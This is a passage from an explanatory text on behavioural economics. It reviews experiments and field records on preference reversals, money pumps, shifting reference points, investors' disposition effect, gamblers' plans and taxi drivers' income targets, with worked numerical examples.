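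### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Psychologists have known of one such inconsistency since the late 1960s. It concerns pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize (the P bet) and one with a lower chance of a larger prize (the $ bet). Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, a pattern called preference reversal. A trader can sell such a person the $ bet at her high price, swap it for the P bet, which she prefers, and buy the P bet back at her lower price.

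The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein talked a male student through this pump in an interview that Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* dates to May 1968. The transcript, headed Lichtenstein and Slovic, gives the two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise loses | Average result | His latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 points | 550 points |
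| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 points | 400 points |

One subject had chosen Bet B over Bet A every time. Lichtenstein sold him Bet A for 550 points, swapped it for Bet B, and then bought Bet B back for 401, leaving him 149 points down. He laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this.

He saw the problem but did not want to change his answers. He still preferred to play Bet B, and he said that cutting his price for Bet A to 399 would only make him look rational, because Bet A was worth more to him than that. No money was at stake, so he could be stubborn without losing any.

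This could work without any change in the student's reference point. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the evidence on what causes such reversals. Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, which inflates the price of the $ bet in particular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sure sum that lay between the prices they had given the two bets. In 66% of the 620 reversals that could be classified, people had priced the $ bet above the sure sum but chose the sum over the bet. In another 24%, they had priced the P bet too low compared with their choices, or had mispriced both bets. Only 10% were cycles in the choices themselves.

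Ownership might still play some part, because a person who names a selling price has to imagine owning the bet. But when Grether and Plott asked people for the sum they would find exactly as good as the bet, without mentioning a sale, reversals were about as common. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people who named buying prices also reversed, though less often. They chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 27% of cases, compared with 43% for selling prices.

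### How the endowment effect limits this pump

Whether the trader profits depends on the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose someone prefers the P bet to the $ bet and would sell the P bet for $3 and the $ bet for $5, but would pay only $2.50 for the $ bet. The trader sells her the $ bet for $2.50, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet from her for $3, so he loses 50 cents. She might also refuse the swap, as Knetsch's students did. If market experience raises what she will pay for the $ bet to $4 and changes nothing else, he makes a dollar a round.

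Loomes and colleagues also found that, in repeated markets, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank as people gained experience, but preference reversal did not. Experience may therefore remove this barrier to trade before it removes the inconsistency that a trader could exploit.

An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether was more encouraging. Of the people who chose the P bet, 75% at first priced the $ bet higher, but only 28% did after five rounds of a second-price selling auction. However, prices in such auctions pull asking prices down, and they can pull them down furthest for the $ bet, whose large prize allows a wide range of plausible prices. Braga also doubts that seeing market prices would help people discover how much they like a gamble.

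### People who lost real money

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran the pump with real money in 1985. According to Braga, their participants chose between the gambles in six pairs and named a price for each of the twelve gambles. The experimenters had told them only that they might have to make any trade that matched their answers. Participants in one group then went through one round of losing trades for every pair in which they had reversed their preference. Everyone then repeated all the tasks.

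| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price difference, first run | Average price difference, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough loss of $7.90 per person in the first run and $2.80 in the second. In the group that nobody pumped, a trader could have taken about $9.10 per person in the first run and $5.70 in the second. Practice alone therefore made people harder to exploit, and losing money seems to have helped more. But the people who were pumped still reversed in 1.6 of the six pairs on average in the second run, and lost money again.

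Chu and Chu (1990) showed 83 participants three pairs of gambles, one pair at a time. Whenever a participant's prices contradicted her choice, the experimenters took her through a round of trades that lost her money, then asked about the same pair again. They repeated this until she stopped losing. The 29 people who gave contradictory answers on the first pair lost money for an average of 1.7 rounds before their answers became consistent.

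| | Reversed on first pair | Reversed on second pair | Reversed on third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already pumped on an earlier pair | – | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| People not yet pumped | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |

On the second pair, the people who had already lost money did only slightly better than the rest, though they had also proved more prone to reversals. By the third pair, people were clearly applying what they had learned on the earlier ones. In all, 46 of the 83 people lost money at least once.

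The participants may have learned less than these figures suggest. Nobody in Chu and Chu's experiment played a gamble, so the participants' tastes didn't affect their earnings. They only had to give consistent answers. Braga concludes that the experiment is not evidence that ordinary markets would eliminate preference reversal.

The size and visibility of the losses probably also contributed to the rapid learning. Glenn Harrison calculated that in an ordinary preference reversal experiment, inconsistent answers cost people an average of only 0.64 cents per decision. Braga thinks this figure is too low because experimenters can't observe part of the cost. Even several times that amount would be easy to overlook, whereas Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's participants saw themselves lose dollars within minutes.

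The experimenters in both studies also held people to answers they had already given. Someone who had just paid $5 for a gamble might have refused to sell its replacement for $3 if each trade had been optional. This matters especially if some reversals are random errors. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reexamined existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that when the incentives reward truthful answers, a model with stable preferences and random errors explains the results as well as any model could. A trader who has to make a new offer each time can't profit by holding the victim to a mistaken answer, as an experimenter can, and can't count on the victim repeating the mistake.

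### What people learned from the pump

In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether exposure to a money pump would make people more consistent even in decisions that nobody could exploit. Participants who had been exposed to the pump then faced hypothetical gambles over experiences in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They became more consistent in these gambles too, mostly by lowering the price they put on the $ bet.

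Cherry and Shogren (2007), as described by Loomes and colleagues, later got the same effects by explaining the pump with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. People in these experiments also tended to put lower values on other long shots that weren't part of the paired choices. So they may have learned a rule of thumb, to be wary of unlikely prizes, whether or not they also learned to make their prices match their choices. The rule would also help Rosa, who overpays for lottery tickets, but it would make her pass up a long shot that was worth its price.

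Loomes and colleagues doubt that ordinary buyers get much training of this kind. They argue that people outside the laboratory usually meet such transparent pumps only in confidence tricks, and probably protect themselves with simple habits like ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. Ignoring such offers also protects people whose preferences are inconsistent.

Peter Bohm (1994) looked for reversals with goods that people actually wanted. He offered a 1976 Volvo and a 1977 Opel to 26 Swedish students who had signed up as possible buyers, asked which car each preferred, and took bids for both. He treated the dependable Volvo as the P bet and the Opel, which was more fun but more likely to break down, as the $ bet. No student bid more for the car he liked less, though four bid the same for both.

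Braga considers the comparison with gambles weak, because an enjoyable drive is no more like a sum of money than reliability is. The students also had five days to think about a single pair, which may be enough to prevent the mistake. People often have that long when they buy a car.

### Cycles from a moving reference point

In 2001, Munro and Sugden knew of no cycles caused by diminishing sensitivity. They did know of Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which people made cyclic choices between lotteries. But Tversky explained those cycles by suggesting that people ignore small differences in probability, whereas diminishing sensitivity makes small changes count for more.

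Experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden around 1990 come somewhat closer to a moving standard. In one of the displays that Braga reproduces, one of 100 numbers is drawn, and the $ bet pays £18 on numbers 1 to 30 while the P bet pays £8 on numbers 1 to 60. Participants chose between bets like these, and between each bet and a sure sum smaller than the P bet's prize. Across four experiments with 576 people, in 13.9% of the sets of three choices, participants chose the P bet over the $ bet, the $ bet over the sure sum, and the sure sum over the P bet. The opposite cycle appeared in only 2.9% of the sets.

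Mispricing can't explain the cycles, because nobody named a price. The experimenters attributed them to regret. On their account, people compare what they get with what the rejected option would have paid, and the rejected option changes from one choice to the next. When Starmer and Sugden later displayed the two options separately, which makes the comparison harder, the cycles became less common. But participants made each choice separately, without trading one gamble for the next or paying a fee.

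Experimenters who tried to move the reference point, as in *Randomizing Endowments* and Heffetz and List's work with mugs and pens, mostly studied single exchanges. They did not test whether people could be led back to where they started but with less money, so they left Munro and Sugden's observation untested.

An experimenter could test the scheme that worked on Omar by selling people about 20 chocolate bars one at a time, a few minutes apart, and then offering to buy them all back at once for less than they paid in total. Comparing them with a second group who bought the same number of bars all at once would show whether the scheme depends on people getting used to each bar before buying the next.

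## Laboratory experiments on sequences of gambles

In Barberis's model of casino gambling, the gambler plans to stop when he is losing and continue when he is winning, but then does roughly the reverse. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found the same pattern among real people in experiments and at a brokerage.

### What people planned and what they did

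The main experiment, which the 2023 working-paper version describes in detail, had 295 online participants. Each bet was on 50 cents, with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it, so no strategy could win or lose money on average. The experimenters divided the participants at random into three groups:

- 97 people could accept or refuse a single bet.
- 99 people could make up to 26 bets, one at a time, and could stop for good after any of them.
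- 99 people faced the same 26 bets but first chose a gain limit and a loss limit. Once they reached either limit, the experiment stopped them automatically.

Of the people who set limits and then gambled, 84% chose a loss limit closer to their starting point than their gain limit was, and 7% did the opposite. On average, they wanted to stop once they had won $7.99 or lost $4.20.

The people who decided bet by bet behaved very differently.

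| | Plans | Actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of winning the first bet, rather than losing it, on the chance of gambling beyond round 3 | 12 points higher | 27 points lower |
| Finished with a loss | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Finished with a gain | 39.5% | 48.1% |

The results in the "Plans" column come from simulating the limits people set. Their plans would have given them many small losses and a few large wins, whereas people who decided bet by bet had many small wins and a few large losses. Since chance alone determined who won the first bet, the 27-point difference must be a reaction to winning or losing. It shrank in later rounds and was no longer statistically significant after round 6.

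Fewer people started gambling in the bet-by-bet group, so the two groups of gamblers may have differed from the outset. Heimer and colleagues checked this by leaving out some of the people who had planned to cut their losses, until the groups were the same size. The difference between plans and choices remained.

### The same reversal at a brokerage

The brokerage records cover 187,521 traders and 15.6 million positions between 2013 and 2015. The traders mostly bet on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money. The brokerage made them set a gain limit and a loss limit whenever they opened a position, but they could move the limits later or close the position by hand.

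When opening positions, 46% of traders most often set the loss limit closer to the purchase price, 32% set the gain limit closer, and 22% kept the brokerage's default of equal distances. After the price moved, traders with a loss most often moved their loss limit further away, and traders with a gain most often sold before reaching their gain limit. In the median position, after allowing for borrowing, the gain limit was initially 3.94 percentage points further from the purchase price than the loss limit. By the time the position closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points further away than the gain limit.

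Investors who sell winners early and hold on to losers show the disposition effect, and these records suggest that many of them did not intend to. The records are harder to interpret than the results of the experiment, where everyone knew the odds and there was no news. Traders may have changed their minds after hearing news or may have been overconfident about their forecasts. Heimer and colleagues think news played little part, since half of the positions lasted less than four hours.

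### Which model fits

Heimer and colleagues compared several theories and concluded that cumulative prospect theory fits best. As with Barberis's gambler, probability weighting makes the plan attractive at the start, and diminishing sensitivity later leads people to abandon it.

They tested the first part of this explanation by turning the two patterns of results into single lotteries. Of 148 new participants, 76% chose to gamble rather than keep their money, and 77% of those picked the lottery that resembled people's plans over the one that resembled their choices.

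None of the other theories explains the whole pattern. Standard expected utility theory does not predict the reversal. Probability weighting without a reference point can make people abandon their plans, but not in opposite directions after gains and losses. Heimer and colleagues also rejected a model in which people fail to foresee that their reference point will move.

In the version of prospect theory that fits the data, gamblers compare their running total with what they had before the first bet. If their reference point had reset after every bet, a win and a loss would have left them in the same position relative to it, and they should have reacted to both in the same way. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that a moving reference point causes problems. Like Barberis's gambler, these people seem to have abandoned their plans even though their reference point did not change.

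Changing the question restored the original pattern. Heimer and colleagues had another 160 people play the first bet and then state limits on how much they were willing to win or lose in total, including that bet. The limit on gains was on average nearly three times the limit on losses, whether people had won or lost the first bet. Heimer and colleagues take this as a reason to think that people's plans are a better guide to what they want than their later choices.

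### Do people know that they will change their minds?

When people could commit to their limits, 95% started gambling, compared with 82% of those who had to decide bet by bet. Some people therefore seem to have declined to gamble because they did not trust themselves to follow a plan. Heimer and colleagues also tested other explanations. Participants found the version with limits harder to understand, if anything, so simplicity can't explain why more of them started. The effort already put into making a plan can't explain it either, because about as many people started when they were asked to decide whether to gamble before setting their limits.

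But this awareness is incomplete. In another experiment, 149 people set limits and then learned whether the limits were binding. They were about as willing to start gambling when they could override their limits as when they could not. Of those who reached a limit they could override, 81% kept gambling.

A casino or broker could exploit this by offering limits that customers can change. Such limits would attract customers who want protection from themselves, but most of these customers would gamble past the limits anyway. Heimer and colleagues have a similar worry about a European rule that requires investment firms to notify clients whose portfolios have lost 10% since the start of the quarter. The notice works like a non-binding loss limit and may encourage clients to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

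In simulations of this experiment based on prospect theory, a gambler who knew that he would change his mind would pay up to 83 cents for a binding plan, more than the stake on a single bet. A naive gambler's total loss of well-being was equivalent to up to $1. Because the bets were fair, neither figure represents money that participants lost. A casino with a house edge could profit when people gamble for longer than they planned, but that would not be a money pump.

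### Prior gains and the chance to break even

Earlier research had found that past results affect how people gamble. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) ran experiments with real money and found that people who have just won take more risk, as if they were playing with the casino's money. They also found that people who have just lost are especially attracted to bets that offer a chance to break even.

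For example, someone who is $30 down might refuse an even chance of winning or losing $10, because she would still be behind if she won. But she might accept a one-in-four chance of winning $30, with a three-in-four chance of losing another $10. Both bets are fair, but only the second can bring her back to zero. The even bets in Heimer and colleagues' experiment were appealing in the same way after a single loss, because one win would cancel it.

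The effect of a prior gain is less clear, because Heimer and colleagues' participants became more likely to stop after winning. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates money people win by gambling from money an experimenter gives them. Money from the experimenter consistently made people take more risk, but gambling winnings did so much less reliably.

Heimer and colleagues' participants also began with money from the experimenters. In a follow-up without this initial money, participants chose between a sure sum and a gamble. The share accepting a single bet fell to 24%, but the differences between the groups stayed about the same. So the initial money may explain why so many people gambled, but not why more of them gambled when they could commit.

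### Paper losses and realised losses

Researchers also disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after losing, with findings in both directions. To reconcile these findings, Imas (2016) argued in *The Realization Effect* that people take more risk after a paper loss, which they have not yet paid, and less after a realised loss, for which they have handed over the money.

In his main experiment, participants could bet up to a fixed amount on each of four rolls of a die. They had a one-in-six chance of getting back seven times their stake, and otherwise lost it. After the third roll, some participants settled their results in cash and others only saw them on a screen. In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated the experiment with 203 people and a maximum bet of €2, and also looked at people who had won.

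| | Change in average bet, results on paper | Change in average bet, results settled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas, after three losses | +23 cents | −15 cents | 38 cents |
| Merkle and colleagues, after three losses | +4 cents | −12 cents | 16 cents |
| Merkle and colleagues, after at least one win | +13 cents | −9 cents | 22 cents |

The 16-cent difference after losses was not statistically significant, and people with paper losses barely raised their bets. The difference after wins was significant, as was the overall effect when Merkle and colleagues combined wins and losses. The evidence is therefore strongest that people bet less after settling their results than while those results are still open. There is weaker evidence that open losses make people bet more than they did before.

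The effect also depends on the kind of bet. Merkle and colleagues found no significant difference in two further experiments, with 304 people in total, where the chance of winning was even or better. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) studied people who mostly chose lotteries with frequent small wins and rare large losses. They took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether the results were realized or only on paper.

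This seems to conflict with Heimer and colleagues, whose participants chased losses with even bets, but the two experiments offered different choices. Heimer and colleagues' participants chose between continuing and stopping for good, while Merkle and colleagues' participants chose how much to stake on one last round. Someone with many rounds ahead can still hope to recover their losses, even if each bet is small.

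### How settling up resets the reference point

Merkle and colleagues explain the effect with a mental account, a running total that a person keeps for one activity, such as an evening's gambling. While the account is open, she judges each new bet together with her earlier results. If she is ahead, a loss only reduces her winnings, so it hurts less than usual. If she is behind, a gain reduces her losses, so it is worth more to her than usual. When she settles up, the account closes and her current wealth becomes the new reference point.

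Suppose Lena's λ is 2 and she is $30 down. She can take a bet that has a one-in-six chance of winning $30 and otherwise loses $5. While her account is open, winning would cancel her earlier loss, so each dollar won counts double, as each dollar lost does. The bet is worth 60/6 − 10 × 5/6, or about 1.7, so she wants it. Once she has settled her losses, the $30 would be an ordinary gain and the bet is worth 30/6 − 10 × 5/6, or about −3.3, so she doesn't want it.

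In theory, this is enough for a money pump:

1. While Lena is $30 down on paper, a trader charges her 50 cents for the bet.
2. Before anyone rolls the die, he has her settle her earlier losses in cash.
3. She now pays him $1.50 to take the bet back.

She again has no bet, and she is $2 poorer, not counting the $30 she had already lost. The trader can repeat this the next time she is $30 down, which may happen soon in a casino. Unlike the trader who misled Mira about her rivals, he doesn't have to tell her anything and only has to choose when she settles up.

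Imas, and Merkle and colleagues, observed the change in risk taking that this scheme needs, but they did not sell people bets and then offer to take them back. People might be reluctant to pay for either trade. Most of the people who had settled their losses still bet something, and a smaller bet is weaker evidence for the scheme than a payment to get rid of a bet would be. The scheme also assumes that settling resets the reference point completely, but Merkle and colleagues' participants bet 22 cents less after settling three losses than in the first round, so settling did not simply return them to their original attitude to risk.

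### How far reference points move without settling

If nobody settles the account, a trader must wait for the reference point to adjust by itself. Lee, Kräussl and colleagues (2010), in *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?*, tracked this adjustment in 111 students who each held an imaginary share that lost value over up to ten periods. After each price change, they asked the students what price would satisfy them next and at what price they would sell. They interpreted a fall in these prices as a fall in the reference point.

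The reference point fell further when the total loss was larger and when the student had been losing for longer, but the size of the loss mattered much more. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may partly reflect forecasts, because a student who expects a share to keep falling may be satisfied with a lower price.

Baucells, Weber and Welfens measured reference points differently. They showed people a series of prices, then asked at what selling price they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. Lee and colleagues object that people may find this hard to judge, and that asking only at the end doesn't show how the reference point moved during the series.

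Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2008) asked people what new price would make them feel the same as the last price change had. Suppose someone buys a share at $30, it rises to $36, and she says it would now have to reach $41 to please her as much as $36 did. The $36 price was $6 above her original reference point, so her reference point must have risen to $35. If the share had instead fallen to $24, and she said that $21 would now feel as bad as $24 did, her reference point would have fallen only to $27.

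According to Lee and colleagues, Arkes and his co-authors found that people adjust more to gains than to losses of the same size. The experiments by Arkes and his co-authors involved a single price change, so they measured how far the reference point moves rather than how quickly it would move over a longer series of changes. The students Lee and colleagues studied only lost money, so the results do not test whether people adjust more to gains than to losses.

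People may also not take less risk once they have adjusted to a loss. Among Lee and colleagues' students who expected further falls, those who had adjusted less were more likely to sell. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who feel far below their reference point may start to fear further losses, instead of becoming less sensitive to them as prospect theory predicts. A trader who knew that someone's reference point had fallen might therefore still misjudge which risks that person would accept.

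Slow adjustment to losses would also delay a trader trying to exploit Dana, because her reference point has to move from zero to $200 and back in each cycle. Suppose her reference point closes 80% of the remaining gap in each period on the way up but only 40% on the way down. It would come within $20 of $200 in two periods but take five to come within $20 of zero, so the trader could complete only one cycle every seven periods.

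## Field records of investors, gamblers, workers and firms

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely control what people compare their results with, so they have to infer it from records of which shares people sold, how long they kept gambling and when they went home from work. These records can show what someone loses by having a reference point or a target, but they seldom cover a full cycle of one person's trades.

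### Investors who sell winners and keep losers

Ignatius (1999), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, summarises Terrance Odean's 1998 study of the disposition effect, which used the records of a discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Odean took the average price an investor had paid for a share as her reference point. If she kept the share on a day when it traded entirely above that price, he counted a paper gain. If it traded entirely below that price, he counted a paper loss. He then calculated

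gains realised / (gains realised + paper gains)

and the same ratio for losses. EarnForex's *Disposition to Keep Losses and Cut Winners*, an article on a trading website, gives the results as 14.8% for gains and 9.8% for losses. Investors were therefore about one and a half times as likely to take an available gain as an available loss.

This habit cost them money, because the winners that Odean's investors sold returned about 3.4 percentage points more on average over the next year than the losers they kept. Taxes added to the cost. Suppose Victor needs $10,000 and has two holdings each worth that much, one bought for $6,000 and the other for $14,000. If he pays 20% tax on gains and can set losses against other gains, selling the winner costs him $800 in tax, while selling the loser would save him $800. Some of that $1,600 difference is only a matter of timing, because he can still claim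 the loss in a later year. At Odean's average, he also gives up about $340 in returns over the next year by keeping the loser instead of the winner.

The tax authority gets its money sooner and the buyer of Victor's winner gets the better return, but neither did anything to cause this. Victor, like the house seller, has made a single bad bargain and has not gone through a cycle of trades.

The investors in Odean's study did not favour selling winners in December, when they had a last chance to claim losses for that tax year. This deadline seems to have been enough to overcome their reluctance to sell losers.

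### Is the purchase price really the reason?

Investors might sell winners because they expect prices to reverse. Odean's figures on later returns suggest that this belief would have been wrong on average, but investors may still have held it. They might also sell winners to stop one share from dominating their portfolio, or keep losers because low-priced shares cost more to trade. Odean found that neither motive explained the pattern.

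Another possibility is that people enjoy realising a gain. If so, they should become noticeably more likely to sell when a share moves from a small loss to a small gain. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found little evidence of such a jump. The probability of selling was V-shaped, so investors were more likely to sell after a large gain or loss than after a small one. Among shares held only briefly, they were much more likely to sell big losers than small losers.

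A V-shaped relation between a share's return and the chance of selling it can still produce a disposition effect if the V is steeper for gains. Suppose an investor has a 1% chance on a given day of selling a share that is still at its purchase price, and this chance rises by 0.1 percentage points for each 1% the share has gained and by 0.05 points for each 1% it has lost. She then has a 3% chance of selling a share that is up 20% and a 2% chance of selling one that is down 20%, even though her chance of selling does not jump when a share crosses its purchase price.

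Mistaken beliefs may contribute more to the disposition effect than preferences do. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) reports an experiment with 237 finance professionals, 34% of whom showed the effect. They seem to have shown it mainly because they revised their beliefs too little after news about an asset.

For example, suppose an asset is equally likely to be a good one, which rises in 60% of periods, or a bad one, which rises in 40%. After two rises, there is a 69% chance that it is good. An investor who puts the chance at only 55% will sell at a price that she would refuse if she had calculated correctly. After two falls, the chance is 31%, but if she thinks it is 45%, she will hold the asset for too long. She therefore sells winners and keeps losers even though she has no reference point.

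The way people place orders can also affect the records. If an investor owns a $30 share and leaves an instruction to sell it at $33, known as a limit order, the sale goes through only if the price rises. Limit orders can therefore make people look keener to sell winners than they are. De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026), in *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, tested this in a laboratory experiment and concluded that the usual measures of the disposition effect are informative despite the possible bias.

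### How the effect changes over time

The disposition effect can change with experience, so it isn't a fixed trait. Feng and Seasholes (2005), in *Do Investor Sophistication and Trading Experience Eliminate Behavioral Biases in Financial Markets?*, found that sophistication and experience together eliminate the reluctance to realise losses but reduce the tendency to realise gains by only 37%, so experienced investors may still sell their winners too soon.

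Experiencing losses seems to have the opposite effect. *Navigating through fear and greed* (Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked 189,530 Chinese investors through a boom and a crash between 2013 and 2016. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing blog, past losses strengthened the disposition effect by about 10%, and past gains weakened it by about as much. People who have lost money may therefore be slower to sell their next losing investment.

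Investors also seem to measure gains and losses from prices more recent than the purchase price. At one online brokerage, customers were more likely to sell shares that had risen since they last logged in, as well as shares that had risen since purchase. In theory, a broker who earns a fee on each trade could use this by prompting customers to check their accounts at well-chosen moments, which would move their reference points much as Mira's trader moved her threshold.

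### Poker players who try to get even

Gamblers who are behind often keep playing, hoping to break even, much as the brokerage customers in Heimer and colleagues' records moved their loss limits further away. In *More skill, less bias?*, Lambrecht (2023) looked for this habit in online poker, where results depend partly on skill.

The records cover two-player tournaments on the site PokerStars between November 2016 and February 2017. Both players paid the same entry fee and played until one had all the chips, so neither could leave halfway with some of the winnings. Lambrecht took the 200 most frequent players in each of three versions of the game and treated matches less than an hour apart as one session. Some players, called chasers, were significantly less likely to end a session when they were behind. Others were less likely to stop when they were ahead, like the people in Thaler and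 Johnson's experiments who gambled with the house's money.

| Version | Less likely to stop when behind (chasers) | Less likely to stop when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, $3.50 entry | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Fast, $3.50 entry | 15.0% | 6.5% |
| Fast, $60 entry | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Lambrecht used a strict statistical test, which put 125 of the 598 classified players into one of these two groups, 72 of them as chasers. Chance alone would have put about six players in either group. Most players showed no clear pattern, and chasing was less than half as common at the higher stakes.

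On average, chasers were more skilled than players with no clear pattern, played more matches and made more money. But they won about 52.6% of their matches when they were behind, compared with 53.8% at other times. The winner of a $3.50 match gets $6.80 after the site's fee, so at these rates a chaser makes an average of about 8 cents a match when behind and 16 cents otherwise. Players with no clear pattern won just as often when they were behind as at other times.

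The estimate is not very precise. Once Lambrecht adjusted for the stakes, the version of the game and the length of the session, the drop in chasers' success shrank from 1.1 to 0.8 percentage points and the evidence for it weakened. Still, the estimate suggests that chasers are hurt by playing worse while they are behind rather than by playing longer, since someone who makes 8 cents a match does not lose money by playing another one.

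The chaser's opponents gain from this, even if they don't know why they are winning more often. The site takes 20 cents from every $3.50 match, so it gains if chasing leads to more matches. Losses can be far larger when someone gambles with an employer's money. Lambrecht mentions the trader Nick Leeson, who lost Barings Bank more than a billion dollars.

These records also make it hard to tell when a player's reference point moves. Lambrecht measured each player's results from the start of the session, but some players may carry losses over into the next one. Players with no clear pattern waited about six hours longer to start another session after losing money than after winning. Chasers came back about as soon as usual after a loss. They may still have been trying to win back the money, or they may have been professionals who played every day whether they won or lost.

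### Taxi drivers and income targets

Professional players might keep playing until they reach a daily income target. Economists have argued about such targets for decades, mostly in the case of taxi drivers, who can choose when to end a shift.

A daily income target can lower a worker's earnings. Suppose a taxi driver earns $30 an hour on busy days and $20 an hour on quiet ones, and always stops when he has made $240. He works 8 hours on a busy day and 12 on a quiet one, making $480 in 20 hours. He would make $500 if he worked 10 hours each day, and $520 if he worked 12 hours on the busy day and 8 on the quiet one. Nobody else receives the $40 he forgoes compared with that last schedule, and passengers have a harder time finding a taxi on busy days.

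According to Lambrecht, Camerer and others found in 1997 that inexperienced drivers set daily income targets and stopped when they reached them. But in 2008, Henry Farber found that although drivers may have a level of income at which they become more likely to stop, this level varies unpredictably from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. In later work with far more trip records, Farber found that drivers tended to work longer when they could earn more per hour, which is the opposite of what a fixed daily target implies.

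Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, reconciled much of this evidence by looking at when during a shift the money came in. Drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, and recent earnings had a much stronger effect than earnings from earlier in the shift. In their model, a driver works toward a reference point that adjusts, after a delay, when he earns more or less than he expected.

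Suppose a driver gets an unexpected $40 at 2:00, and his reference point closes half the remaining gap every hour. By 3:00 he feels $20 ahead, and by 5:00 only $5 ahead, so the money hardly affects whether he goes home then. If he had received it at 4:50, he would have felt almost the full $40 ahead at 5:00 and might have stopped. A researcher who looks only at his total for the day would see the same extra $40 in both cases and could conclude that he has no target.

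A company that wanted drivers to stay on the road could shift their reference points by paying bonuses early in the shift, so that drivers were used to the money by the evening. But the drivers would be paid for the extra hours, and might earn more than if they had followed their old targets. An adaptive reference point can limit a loss here, because a driver who gets used to a good morning's earnings is less likely to go home in the middle of a busy day.

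### Firms that compare themselves with rivals

Managers judge a firm's results against its own past and against its competitors, as Dixon's firms judged theirs against the average. Henrich Greve (1998), in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change*, tested whether this affects risk taking in American radio. A station that changes its format, for example from country music to rock, may lose its old listeners without attracting new ones. Greve found that stations were less likely to change format when they performed above the levels suggested by their own past and by other stations.

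March's account of aspirations and risk predicts this, but a manager without any aspiration level might behave the same way. A shrinking audience is evidence that the format isn't working, and a rival's success may be evidence that another format would work better. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need rivals' results to change for a reason from which the manager could learn nothing about his own station's prospects.

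A station's comparisons with its own past and with its rivals can also conflict, as when its share of listeners has risen from 5% to 6% but its rivals average 8%. Ross found that risk taking depends on which reference point the decision maker is focusing on, which suggests that either comparison could determine how much risk the station's managers take.

A radio station would be in a money pump if a consultant persuaded it to switch to rock whenever its rivals pulled ahead and back to country whenever they fell behind, charging a fee each time without improving its audience. A change of format is not in itself a loss, since it may have been a good gamble. To detect a money pump, a researcher would have to follow the same station through several changes and know what it paid for them.

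### Putting a price on inconsistent shopping

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) came closer to measuring a money pump. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, they proposed an index that assigns a monetary value to inconsistencies in a household's purchases.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example with two goods, which could be apples and pears. In January, when an apple costs $1 and a pear $2, a shopper buys one apple and two pears for $5. In February the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for $5. In each month she could have bought the other month's basket for $4.

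A trader who starts with one apple and two pears could sell them to her in January for $5 and buy the other basket in the shops for $4. In February he could sell her that basket for $5 and buy the first one back for $4. He would then have the fruit he started with and $2 more.

For a cycle of m purchases, the money pump index is

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₘ·xₘ]

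Here x₁ is the first basket, p₁ is the list of prices when the shopper bought it, and p₁·x₁ is what it cost her. The numerator is the trader's profit and the denominator is her spending, so the index in the example is 2/10, or 20%. A cycle counts only if the next basket would have cost her no more than she spent each time, and less at least once.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket records. Of 494 households, 396 made purchases that violated the standard consistency condition, but the violations were mostly small, with an average index of about 6%. The index is the share of the money spent on the purchases in a cycle that a trader could have extracted. At 6%, a trader could have made about $36 from a household that spent $300 in each of two periods.

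Kader (2026) calculates in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* that a household's 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of exactly ten purchases, though not all of these are necessarily violations. Smeulders and others proved in 2013 that finding the exact average over all cycles is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large set of records. Researchers therefore often averaged only the short cycles.

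Kader instead puts the purchases in a random order and uses that order to select a small set of cycles from which all the others can be built. For 25 purchases, the set contains 576 cycles. Kader gives less weight to cycles that appear in more of these sets, then averages over many random orders. The method took seconds on the 396 inconsistent households. Its results were close to those Echenique and colleagues had obtained from cycles of up to four purchases, so leaving out longer cycles had introduced little error.

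### Why the index does not identify a moving reference point

The trader in the fruit example is imaginary. The shopper paid the shops' normal prices, and the $2 went to the shops, which had not planned to exploit her. She also did not return to where she started, because she ate both baskets. The index measures how much she could have saved by buying the same baskets in a different order.

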